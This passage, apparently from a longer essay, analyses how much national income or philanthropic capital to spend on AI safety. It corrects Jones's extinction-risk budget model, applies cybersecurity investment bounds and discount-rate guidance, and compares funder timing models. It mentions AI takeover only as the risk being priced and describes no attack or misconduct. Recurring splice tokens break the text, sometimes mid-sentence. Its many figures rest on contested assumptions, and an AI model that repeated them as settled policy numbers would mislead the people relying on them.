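| 5% | 8.3% | 0.83 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 15.8% | 1.58 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 23.2% | 2.32 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The budgets in the last three rows also appear among Jones's published results, for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. They match because, with a ten-year window, dividing the right side by T has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Each of Jones's selfish ten-year results is therefore the correct budget for a risk ten times as large as the one Jones used.

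To get back to 15.8% at a risk of 1%, a planner would have to value an American life at $100 million. Jones is right that the $10 million figure leaves out whatever AI may add to living standards and lifespans, but a tenfold increase is hard to defend. As shown earlier, even doubling consumption would add at most 17%.

Counting one future generation changes the baseline answer more than any other variation Jones tried. It raises the value of survival from 122 to about 448 years and the return on the first dollar from 0.42 to 1.55. The best budget is then 4.9% of GDP a year, or 2.7% if the future generation's value is scaled down for ageing as well. So at a risk of 1% and with Jones's baseline effectiveness, the selfish case for spending fails, but even modest concern for later generations justifies a large programme. Jones instead presents the selfish case as sufficient and future generations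 as an additional reason to spend.

The first dollar spent nearly pays for itself in one other case. It returns 98 cents if spending a full year's GDP would remove 80% of the mitigable risk instead of half.

The rule of thumb's figure shrinks in the same way. Over a ten-year window, the value of survival is 18 times the consumption of the whole period, so the product falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%. Jones introduces the 1% as a risk over two decades, and for a window of that length the product would be 0.09%.

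The simulations change even more when every year of spending counts as a cost. With inputs from Jones's baseline ranges, some spending is optimal in only about 15% of them, compared with 67% in the published version, and the average best budget falls from 8.1% of GDP to about 0.5%. The claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases therefore doesn't hold for risks between 0 and 2%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, some spending is optimal in about half of the simulations.

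A smaller problem also biases the result toward spending. The model treats consumption and GDP as the same thing, but American GDP per head is about $85,000 and consumption only $56,000. Jones divides the value of life by the smaller number, then reports the budget as a share of the larger one. Using $85,000 for both would mean the first dollar brings back 28 cents instead of 42, and the break-even risk rises from 2.4% to 3.6%.

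### What survives

Jones's broader argument holds up better than the 15.8% figure. Jones argues, without appealing to the far future, that people alive today have reason to spend a lot to avoid extinction. This is still true if the risk is a few percent or more. If the median estimates of 5% or 10% from the survey of AI researchers were risks over the next ten years, the corrected model would recommend spending 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP a year. But the survey didn't ask about the next ten years, and a risk spread over a century would mostly fall outside that period.

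Moderate changes in belief still lead to large changes in the budget. At a risk of 2.3% the best budget is zero, and at 2.6% it is 1% of GDP. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely, so a planner who uses this model has little reason to be reassured by a best guess just below the threshold for spending.

The productivity of spending matters just as much. At $6.8 million for each of 340 million Americans, cutting the risk by one basis point is worth about $230 billion to people now alive in the United States, so spending is worthwhile if a basis point costs less than that. Jones's baseline price of about $840 billion is too high, but the prices implied by Shulman and Thornley's programme and the Rethink Priorities scenarios are far below the limit, at $40 billion or less. If either of these lower estimates is close to right for AI, the first few billion dollars are an excellent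 investment even at a risk of 1%. The same prices would not hold for a budget in the trillions.

More recently, Jones has emphasised a much smaller number. In the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls it easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP on safety, or about $100 billion a year. Ten years of that would cost $1 trillion and would have to lower the probability of extinction by a little over four basis points to pay for itself. With Jones's own baseline effectiveness, it would lower it by only about 1.2 basis points. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious price of $40 billion per basis point, it would lower it by 25, if returns didn't diminish. So $100 billion a year is defensible, but only with evidence that safety work is several times as productive as Jones's model assumes, or that the risk is several times as high.

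In Gilson's article, Jones declines to name an exact figure but says the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could well be correct, since it requires only that the first dollars beyond current spending be productive, a far easier condition to meet than the one for spending a sixth of national income.

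## How do discounting, productivity and the length of the window change the yearly rate?

If every year of spending counts as a cost, the best yearly rate in the exponential model satisfies

e^(kTs) = k × B × (1 − s)^θ

This is the corrected form of Jones's condition, for any level of risk aversion θ. The product kB is the return on the first dollar. After T years of spending at the rate s, that return has fallen by a factor of e^(kTs), because the cheapest reductions in risk come first. The term (1 − s)^θ allows for risk aversion. As before, the best rate is zero if kB is 1 or less.

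Jones's baseline inputs fall below that threshold, so a higher risk makes a better example. Suppose the baseline risk is 5% over ten years and the other inputs are unchanged, so that money can remove half of the risk, effectiveness is 0.5, the discount rate is about 1% and θ is 2. The mitigable loss B is then 3.05 years of consumption, k is 0.693, and the first dollar returns $2.12. The return falls to $1 once people have spent 1.08 years of GDP. They should stop a little earlier, because someone living on 92% of normal consumption values each dollar about 19% more. The last dollar must therefore return $1.19, which happens at 0.83 years of GDP, or 8.3% of GDP a year for ten years.

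Taking logarithms of both sides gives kTs = ln(kB) + θ·ln(1 − s). When s is small the last term nearly vanishes, which leaves

sT ≈ ln(kB)/k

The left side is the total budget in years of GDP, and T affects the right side only through B. So in the model the yearly rate is roughly a total budget divided by the length of the window. In the example this gives 10.8% a year, which is too high because the approximation ignores risk aversion. A better approximation, s ≈ ln(kB)/(kT + θ), gives 8.4%.

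The budget rises with the logarithm of the stakes, not in proportion to them. Each doubling of the risk in the earlier table, from 5% to 10% and then to 20%, adds about 7.5 percentage points to the yearly rate, but halving the risk from 5% to 2.5% cuts the rate to only 0.6%.

### Why better safety work can mean a smaller budget

In this model, higher productivity raises the budget only up to a point. The approximate budget, ln(kB)/k, is zero when kB is 1, because work that unproductive isn't worth buying. It peaks when kB equals e (about 2.72), at B/e, or about 37% of the mitigable loss. It then declines, because when the work is very productive, a little spending removes most of the mitigable loss.

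With B at 3.05 years, the ceiling is 1.12 years of GDP, or 11.2% a year for ten years. Risk aversion lowers the highest rate to 9.2%, reached at an effectiveness of about 0.66. At that peak, people remove exactly 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the mitigable risk, whatever their risk aversion. With an effectiveness of 0.99, they should spend only 5.5% a year, but this removes 92% of the mitigable risk. So a low recommended budget can reflect highly effective spending rather than a minor danger.

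### The same bound in cybersecurity

Economists who study computer security know this ceiling well. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra security an attack succeeds with probability v, and the expected loss is vL, where L is the cost of a breach times the chance of an attack. They considered two families of curves for the effect of spending z on the chance of a breach:

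v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz+1)

Here α and β measure the productivity of security. In both families the best investment never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss. In the first family, the limit is 25% if β is 1. The second family is the exponential curve in another notation, with k equal to −α·ln v, so the two have the same ceiling. The limit also holds if no spending can remove some of the risk, which corresponds to a mitigable share φ below 1.

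Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses, because it assumes that companies are indifferent to risk. They expected a risk-averse company to spend more, since security works partly like insurance. In Jones's model, risk aversion (θ) reduces spending, because survival is at stake rather than money and a higher θ only makes the payments more painful. The 37% ceiling therefore still holds, and the best budget lies further below it.

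Their second family also makes very vulnerable information harder to protect, a feature that Jones's model lacks. In one of their examples, with L at $400,000, the company should invest only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Something similar may apply to AI. People who think the risk is high often think so because they expect alignment to be difficult, and in that case k should fall as δ0 rises. Someone who raises the risk in the example from 5% to 10% but cuts effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.2 should spend 7.2% a year instead of 8.3%.

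The ceiling applies to costs and losses over the same period. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to equipment and skills that last for years. The yearly cost of owning these assets, including interest and depreciation, still can't exceed 37% of the yearly expected loss. But if the discount rate is 3% and the assets lose 10% of their value each year, they can be worth up to 2.8 times the yearly expected loss. A government that compared the full price of a large purchase with a single year's expected loss could wrongly conclude that it was overspending.

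### Curves that break the bound

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a universal limit. Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it holds for every log-convex curve, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), but it doesn't hold for all curves. On a log-convex curve, each unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk as the unit before it, or a smaller one. The exponential curve is a borderline case because the proportion stays constant.

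The best budget X is at most B/e. To prove this, let m be the fraction of the mitigable risk that remains at X, and let h be the proportion of that remaining risk that spending removes per unit at X. The last unit is worth exactly what it costs, so hmB = 1. Every earlier unit removed at least the proportion h of the risk remaining at the time, so m is at most e^(−hX). Multiplying hmB = 1 by X gives X = hX·mB, which is at most hX·e^(−hX)·B. Since y·e^(−y) is never greater than 1/e, X is at most B/e.

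The bound can fail when each additional dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the one before. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves on which spending z leaves a risk proportional to (1 − z/b)^n, so a finite sum b buys complete protection. The best budget can approach 50% of the expected loss if n is just above 2, and 100% if n is just above 1. With n just above 1, the curve is almost a straight line, so if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly every dollar up to complete protection is too.

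The table applies the same test to the curves in this field. For simplicity it ignores risk aversion.

| Effect of total spending X | Largest best budget, as a share of the mitigable loss |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, difficulty spread over a factor of 10,000 | 11% |
| Remaining risk proportional to 1/(1 + αX) | 25% |
| Risk removed proportional to X^0.3, up to the mitigable limit | 30% |
| Exponential | 37% |
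| Logarithmic, difficulty spread over a factor of 10 | 43% |
| Remaining risk proportional to (1 − X/b)² | 50% |
| Risk removed proportional to X^0.6, up to the mitigable limit | 60% |
| One problem with a known cost | Almost 100% |

The best budget can also exceed the bound when protection follows an S-curve. For the S-curve in the earlier comparison of four curves, the best budget was 1.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 40% of the mitigable loss. Fixed costs have a similar effect, because people have to pay them before any protection begins.

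Whether 37% is a sensible ceiling therefore depends mostly on how well people understand the problem. If an asteroid is on a known course and engineers know what a deflection mission costs, people should be willing to pay nearly the full value of avoiding the impact. They should pay a much smaller share of the value at stake for research on a problem whose difficulty is uncertain by a factor of thousands. AI safety looks more like the second case, so 37% is probably a generous limit for it, though a large project with a clear end point could be an exception.

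### How sensitive is the yearly rate?

Each row of the next table changes one input of the 5% example. In every row, the baseline risk is 5% over the whole window. For discount rates of 3% and 7%, the calculation divides the value of survival by 1.03^10 and 1.07^10.

| Case | Return on the first dollar (kB) | Best yearly rate | Total cost (years of GDP) | Mitigable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
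| Example: 1% discount rate, ξ = 0.5, 10 years | $2.12 | 8.3% | 0.83 | 44% |
| Discount rate 3% | $1.74 | 6.2% | 0.62 | 35% |
| Discount rate 7% | $1.19 | 1.9% | 0.19 | 13% |
| Effectiveness 0.2 | $0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness 0.8 | $4.91 | 8.8% | 0.88 | 76% |
| Effectiveness 0.99 | $14.06 | 5.5% | 0.55 | 92% |
| Window 5 years | $2.60 | 16.9% | 0.84 | 44% |
| Window 20 years | $1.28 | 1.5% | 0.31 | 19% |
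| Window 20 years, no ageing adjustment | $2.55 | 5.9% | 1.18 | 56% |

Effectiveness greatly affects the budget near the threshold of about 0.28, but has little effect on it above that. The budget is nearly the same for any effectiveness between 0.5 and 0.8, although the resulting safety differs a great deal.

Risk aversion has a moderate effect. The best rate is 10.8% if θ is 0 and 6.8% if it is 4.

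### Longer windows

Lengthening the window from five years to ten halves the yearly rate and hardly changes total spending, as the approximation suggests. Lengthening it from ten to twenty cuts the rate by more than four fifths, because total spending falls too. Most of the fall in the total comes from Jones's ageing adjustment, which leaves the average person with only 20 of their remaining 40 years of life after a twenty-year wait.

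The adjustment suits a planner who counts only people alive today, but it is slightly too strict even for them. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and everyone dies at 80. After twenty years, a quarter of today's people have died and the rest have 30 years left on average, so the average per original person is 22.5 years instead of 20. This small correction raises the best rate for a twenty-year window from 1.5% to 2.3% because that case is so close to the threshold.

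Dropping the adjustment is equivalent to counting the people born during the window, if the population's age structure stays about the same. That seems the more natural choice for a government, which will be responsible for those people by the time the danger arrives. It raises the yearly rate to 11.5% for a ten-year window and 5.9% for a twenty-year one.

A longer window reliably lowers the best yearly rate only when the total risk is fixed. The table uses a total risk of 5% for every window, which suits a single dangerous step that might come sooner or later. If the yearly hazard is constant instead, the total risk is about 2.5% over five years and nearly 10% over twenty. The best yearly rates, with the ageing adjustment, are then 5.0% for five years, 8.3% for ten and 5.7% for twenty.

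### Discounting within the window

Ten years is a short time for discounting to work. At 3% a year, a benefit ten years away keeps 74% of its value, and even at 7% it keeps 51%. In the better approximation, each extra percentage point on the discount rate takes about one percentage point off the yearly spending rate. The effect is small for a planner who starts well above the threshold and decisive for one who starts near it:

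| Baseline risk over ten years | Best rate at 1% discounting | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 17.1% |

But these figures come from only a partial test, because they change the discount rate and leave everything that depends on it alone.

The calculation discounts the value of survival over the whole window but not the cost, so a payment in year ten counts as much as one made today. That suits a programme paid for at the start, as Shulman and Thornley assume in their cautious case. In Jones's model, people pay every year. With a 7% discount rate, discounting their payments too raises the best yearly spending rate from 1.9% to 5.5%.

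The other is the value of a statistical life (VSL). What people pay to avoid a risk today reflects all their remaining years, so it already includes their discounting. If a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years are worth 180 years of consumption, each year of life is worth about 5.5 years of consumption at a discount rate of 1%, but about 13 at 7%. The higher rate also reduces the loss from ageing. At 7%, the last ten years of a 40-year span account for only 7% of its present value, so waiting ten years reduces the value of remaining life by 7%, instead of the 25% that Jones subtracts.

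| Calculation for the 5% example | 1% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount only the value of survival | 8.3% | 6.2% | 1.9% |
| Discount the yearly costs as well | 8.9% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Also recalculate the value of a year of life to fit the same VSL | 9.4% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Keep the value of a year of life at its 1% level instead | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0 |

The last two rows interpret the 7% discount rate differently. If 7% is an estimate of people's own impatience, the VSL they reveal in the labour market stays the same, so the discount rate hardly matters and the recommended spending is almost 8% of GDP a year. If people discount at 1% but their government applies 7%, the government also reduces the value of all their later years, and the recommended spending falls to nothing. Analysts who vary the discount rate should therefore say which interpretation they mean.

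### Official discount rates

US federal agencies use different discount rates for different kinds of analysis. For regulations, *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules, confirms that analysts must report results at both 3% and 7%. These rates come from 2003 guidance that the White House budget office (OMB) reinstated in February 2025, when it withdrew a 2023 update (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). For leases and cost-effectiveness studies, OMB (2026) sets much lower real rates, based on forecast Treasury yields: 1.3% over five years, 1.6% over ten and 2.0% over twenty. Those lower rates don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment, so a federal analyst assessing a safety rule would have to use 3% and 7%.

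HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives Britain's discount rate as 3.5% after inflation for short-term proposals. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, but these later rates don't affect a ten-year window. If only the value of survival is discounted, at 3.5%, the best yearly spending in the example is 5.6% of GDP.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects and 1.5% for "social insurance". Social insurance means measures against severe risks to the whole of society, such as pandemic preparedness and defence against the largest terrorist attacks, which bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing worst. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best yearly spending rate in the example is 7.8%.

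AI safety partly fits the description. It protects against a severe risk to everyone, but people who survive the arrival of advanced AI may be unusually rich. For spending on this scale, which could change the whole economy, Freeman and Groom recommend an explicit analysis of welfare rather than a standard discount rate. Jones's model is a simple version of such an analysis.

### What AI-driven growth would do to the rate

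The British rate is built on the Ramsey formula,

r = ρ + θg

where r is the discount rate for money, ρ is pure time preference and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The second term is there because a richer person gets less out of an extra pound. HM Treasury uses 0.5% for ρ, 1 for θ and 2% for g, and adds 1% for catastrophic risk. That addition is awkward here. A model that already includes the chance of extinction would count the same danger twice if it also discounted for it.

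Freeman and Groom would lower growth to 1.5% and raise θ to 1.25. They also subtract half a percentage point, because the possibility of rare economic disasters gives people a reason to save. The formula then gives 1.875%, which they round to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and foreign practice. They then add 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project, which gives their 3%.

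Much faster growth would sharply raise the discount rate. In an earlier paper, Jones considered AI that raises growth to 10% a year. With ρ at 1% and θ at 2, the formula gives a discount rate of 21%, compared with 5% when growth is 2%. With continuous compounding, a dollar in ten years would be worth about 12 cents today instead of 61.

A planner who applied a 21% discount rate to a VSL fixed at $10 million would find that the first dollar in the 5% example returned only 29 cents, and would spend nothing. This would be a serious error, because the growth that raises the discount rate would also make people willing to pay much more to reduce their risk of death. Consumption would be 2.7 times as high after ten years. If a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, the VSL would by then be about eight times as high, which more than cancels the part of the discount rate that comes from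 growth. The best budget would rise slightly, from 8.3% to 9.4% of GDP a year.

Freeman and Groom make the same adjustment for health. Britain currently discounts health benefits at 1.5%, a rate that leaves out the growth term. They would discount health at the same rate as everything else but let its money value rise over time. If that value rose by about 2% a year, the result would be nearly the same as under the present rule. Either method works, but using the full rate with a fixed value would undervalue future health benefits.

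The 21% would also apply only in years when the economy grew that fast. If growth stayed at 2% for eight years and then jumped to 10% for two, the average discount rate over the decade would be 8.2%. Investors don't seem to expect even that, since the real yield on ten-year British government bonds was 1.7% in June 2026, according to Freeman and Groom. If investors are wrong and people do become much richer before the window closes, giving up a dollar late in the window will hurt less than giving one up now. That is a reason to spend later if late spending protects as well as early spending.

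## When within the window should the money be spent?

Spending at a constant yearly rate is rarely the best schedule, though it is simple to calculate. If the hazard is the same in every year of a ten-year window, lasting protection bought at the end of year five covers only half the risk. A planner who waits until then must double the money to do as much good, which requires a return of about 15% a year.

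At any point in such a window, waiting a little longer is worthwhile only if the yearly return is higher than one divided by the number of years left. With ten years left, the threshold is 10%, so a planner who earns 5% should spend everything immediately, and one who earns 20% should wait until five years are left. If the catastrophe can instead happen only at the end of the window, any positive return is a reason to wait until the last moment.

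These answers are extreme because they leave out diminishing returns within each year. Money buys less research when it is spent all at once, because there are only so many researchers to hire. If a year's research rises with the 0.3 power of that year's spending, as Cook and Corlouer assume, ten equal yearly payments produce five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year. The best schedule therefore spends something every year, and the other factors only shift spending earlier or later. The table shows what share of all spending should fall in the first five years of ten, if the cut in risk is proportional to the research finished so far.

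| Yearly return on savings | Single draw at the end | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 5% | 41% | 76% |
| 20% | 19% | 57% |

One reason to wait is that research can go stale. If findings lose 10% of their value a year, the 41% in the table falls to 26%. Waiting also gives people time to learn which dangers are real. A newer argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do much of the research at a fraction of today's price. But some research takes years however much money it gets, which is a reason to start spending early.

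Most work on the timing of spending concerns donors, who hold a stock of capital and can invest what they don't spend. Their yearly spending rate is a share of that capital, whereas a society's is a share of GDP.

### What to do first and what to leave until later

The best date also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) starts from what he calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing a threat clearly when it is far off. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same work would be worth more later, when people understand the threat better.

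Other work gains from an early start. Correcting a wrong course saves more the sooner it happens, and people trained early can use their skills for longer. Early recruits can also bring in others, and Ord thinks an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Ord is less sure about the case for starting early on work with serial depth, where many stages must be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. The business examples Ord knows of suggest that such work needs a head start of a couple of years at most.

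Ord finds it plausible that early research on a specific danger is worth less than a tenth as much as later research, and that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Ord therefore advises spending the first decade mostly on building capacity and the following decades on research, with exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the field academic standing.

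That advice assumed, based on a survey of experts, that AI would reach roughly human level in 25 to 35 years. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) now gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 240 times as large in 30 years, but only nine times as large in 12. It would have to grow by 47% a year to turn one hour into a hundred by 2038. A ten-year window makes the case for building the movement first much weaker, but doesn't eliminate it.

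Projects that take several years can still be worth starting. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have any influence keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

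### Preparing for early or late arrival

To decide which arrival date to prepare for, Cotton-Barratt compares the value v of a unit of work on AI within 20 years of 2015 (S) and on AI 20 to 70 years away (L). Each value is the probability p of that case times the unit's chance of solving the problem. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline and n measures how relevant today's work will prove to be. The ratio of the two values is then

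v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs.

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work to prepare for it was still about three times as valuable, because so few people would have time to do any.

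This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that the field grows exponentially and any boost to it lasts. If people raise the total work done so far by 1%, the total is still 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that comes. With logarithmic returns, a 1% boost adds the same amount to the chance of success at any date, so the length of the wait drops out. One unit of work is a larger proportional boost to a problem that has received less of it, which gives

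v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

With the median estimates, this ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late arrival is about 50% more valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the models, and notes that assuming unlimited exponential growth overstates the value of work on late arrival. The inputs are also very uncertain. In the first model, the ratio is 0.12 if every input takes its lowest estimate and about 150 if every input takes its highest.

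Today's shorter timelines change the first input, p(S)/p(L), the most. A median of 2038 puts more than half of the probability within 20 years, so this ratio is above 1. With the other medians unchanged, preparing for early arrival is more than 15 times as valuable as preparing for late arrival in the first model and more than 3 times as valuable in the second. But this mostly means that 20 years is no longer a useful dividing line between early and late arrival.

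The two models disagree again when the dividing line is five years. If the chance of arrival within five years is one in five, the probability ratio is 0.25. If yearly effort grows by 20% a year, arrival in 12 years leaves time for 5.3 times as much work as arrival in five. The first model gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 5.3, or 2.0, and the second gives 0.25 × 3, or 0.75. So the choice still depends on how much later work today's work attracts, as it did in 2015.

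Neither model accounts for how good the future would be if people solved the problem. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), two researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, estimated the value of a future without AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. One put the value 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other put it 54% higher, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Correcting for this would cut the 2.0 above to between 1.3 and 1.6. The researchers add that they might have reached the opposite ranking on another day.

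Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start now should mostly prepare for early arrival, while funders should aim nearer to 2035. Funders should aim later because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and a slower transition gives them longer to buy research from AI systems.

### An optimal schedule for one funder

Cook and Corlouer put most of these forces into a single calculation. One funder controls all the money for AI safety, and decides at each moment how much to spend on research, how much to spend on influence over AI developers, and how much to invest. If x is spending on research, y is spending on influence and r is the return on savings, capital M changes at the rate

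M′ = rM − x − y

The stocks of research R and influence I grow with spending and decay with time. With the inputs that Cook chose,

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c·y^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25I

Research loses about 3% of its value a year and influence about 25%, so half of any influence is gone in less than three years. The factor I^0.3 means that people who already have influence find it easier to gain more. The factor c falls over time as more groups compete for the developers' attention. Cook assumed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

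The two stocks combine into preparedness,

P = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where γ is the weight on research and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is the S-curve

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

where l is the steepness of the curve and P₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance. The funder doesn't know the arrival date, only a probability density f(t), and chooses the spending schedule that maximises

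U = ∫ f(t)·Q(t)·e^(−dt) dt

with d, the discount rate, at 2% a year. It stands for other catastrophes and for the chance that someone else solves the problem first.

Under the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research at every moment adds as much to the discounted chance of success as the last dollar spent on influence or a dollar saved for later. At a return of 20%, a saved dollar becomes $1.20 in a year, so a dollar spent today has to do as much good as $1.20 spent next year. Cook and Corlouer solve the resulting differential equations numerically, and warn that the solver doesn't always find the best schedule.

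The table gives results for nine cases. Success is called easy if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, medium if 10%, and hard if 4%. The first figure in each cell is the average share of capital to spend per year from 2022 to 2030. The second is how much the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success, compared with spending 4% of capital every year.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
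|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year, gain 38% | 18% a year, gain 18% | 15% a year, gain 12% |
| Medium | 30% a year, gain 39% | 12% a year, gain 15% | 10% a year, gain 12% |
| Hard | 35% a year, gain 12% | 8% a year, gain 6% | 5–6.5% a year, gain 2% |

The spending splits roughly evenly between research and influence. Hard problems warrant faster spending than easier ones if AGI is near, and slower spending if it is far off. When AGI is decades away, a funder on the flat bottom of the S-curve of returns gains little from spending early and does better to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part.

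The gains are small relative to the differences in the rates. In the medium case with a 2040 median, tripling the yearly spending rate from 4% to 12% for a decade and then following the best schedule raises the chance of success by 15%. Judging by Cook and Corlouer's tests of different budgets, starting with about a third more money would raise it by roughly as much. Timing matters most in the easy and medium cases with a 2030 median, which are the closest to a ten-year window.

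The funder may also get a warning shortly before AGI arrives. If the funder can then spend 10% of the remaining capital in six months, the discounted chance of success rises by 36%. If it can spend 20% in a year, the chance rises by 56%. Surprisingly, the possibility of a warning also raises the best rate of spending before the warning comes. This is probably because, in the model, existing research and influence make last-minute spending more productive.

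Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now out of date. They wrote in October 2022, when the median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2040. They put the capital available for AI safety at $4 billion, out of about $32 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. More than half of the $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. They also assumed the movement's capital was growing by 20% a year.

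A later test by Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best fixed rate was then only 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. Cook cautions that the test used few samples, but a funder who doesn't know the inputs should give these figures more weight than the 35%. Even these rates are higher than the funders' actual rate at the time, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3%.

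Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of research the funder doesn't control. If universities and companies do a lot of safety research anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

### Why the recommended rates differ so much

A much simpler model produces most of the same range. Suppose AI arrives with the same probability h each year, the chance of success is proportional to the research finished by then, and money left over is worthless. Research done this year counts as long as AI hasn't already arrived. If a year's research rises with spending to the power a, and savings earn r, the best share of capital to spend each year is

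(h − a·r)/(1 − a)

With a at 0.3, the best yearly rates are:

| Yearly chance that AI arrives | Return 5% | Return 20% | Return 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Keep saving | Keep saving |
| 10% | 12% | 6% | Keep saving |
| 20% | 26% | 20% | 7% |

In three of the cells, savings grow so quickly that another year's delay always looks worthwhile. That result is unrealistic, because no investment earns 50% for ever, but it shows how much the schedule depends on the assumed return. Research going stale doesn't affect the schedule here. The expected wait before AI arrives is the same whichever year the research is done, so decay lowers the value of every year's work equally.

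*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Dickens, 2021) reaches much lower spending rates by giving leftover money a value. In its model, the funder chooses once a decade how much to spend on research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. Both unknowns follow lognormal distributions, which allow for values many times the median. If AGI arrives before enough research is done, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder's benefit is the logarithm of the remaining capital.

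Spending in this model peaks at about 3% of capital a year around 2050 if that is the median arrival date. If the median is ten years away, spending is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent a far larger share of capital each decade, in some cases all of it. The assumption about leftover money therefore probably explains much of the gap between Dickens's 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 25–35% for near arrival.

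It is hard to say whether money will matter after AGI. Dickens points out that AGI might transform the economy and make charitable savings useless, or might leave people with plenty of good uses for them. For someone whose only aim is to get through the window, leftover money has no value by definition. This supports the higher rates, but not Cook and Corlouer's other inputs.

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) uses a simpler rule for personal donations. Early gifts can compound and late gifts benefit from better information, so someone unsure which effect is larger might give the same amount every year until AI transforms the world. If that will happen in five years, the donor gives 20% of their starting wealth each year. If it will happen in ten, they give 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, they give 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a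 year for the next five.

The rule gives more weight to early dates than an average would. The average date in that example is 7.5 years away, which alone would suggest giving 13% a year. With a median of seven years and a wide spread around it, Dickens's charts show giving that starts at about 20% of wealth in the first year and then declines. Dickens recommends recalculating every year, since each year without AI's arrival changes the odds.

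The rule leaves out investment returns, and a commenter objected that funds specialising in AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens, who assumes about 5%, replied that a few years of very high returns are no reason to expect more, since other investors can see them too. In the table above, if AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, raising the return from 5% to 50% cuts the best yearly spending rate from 26% to 7%.

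### When other donors are spending too

Assuming that one funder controls all the money simplifies the problem, because a donor with only part of it also has to consider what the others will do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies donors who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing at first and the impatient donors spend nothing later.

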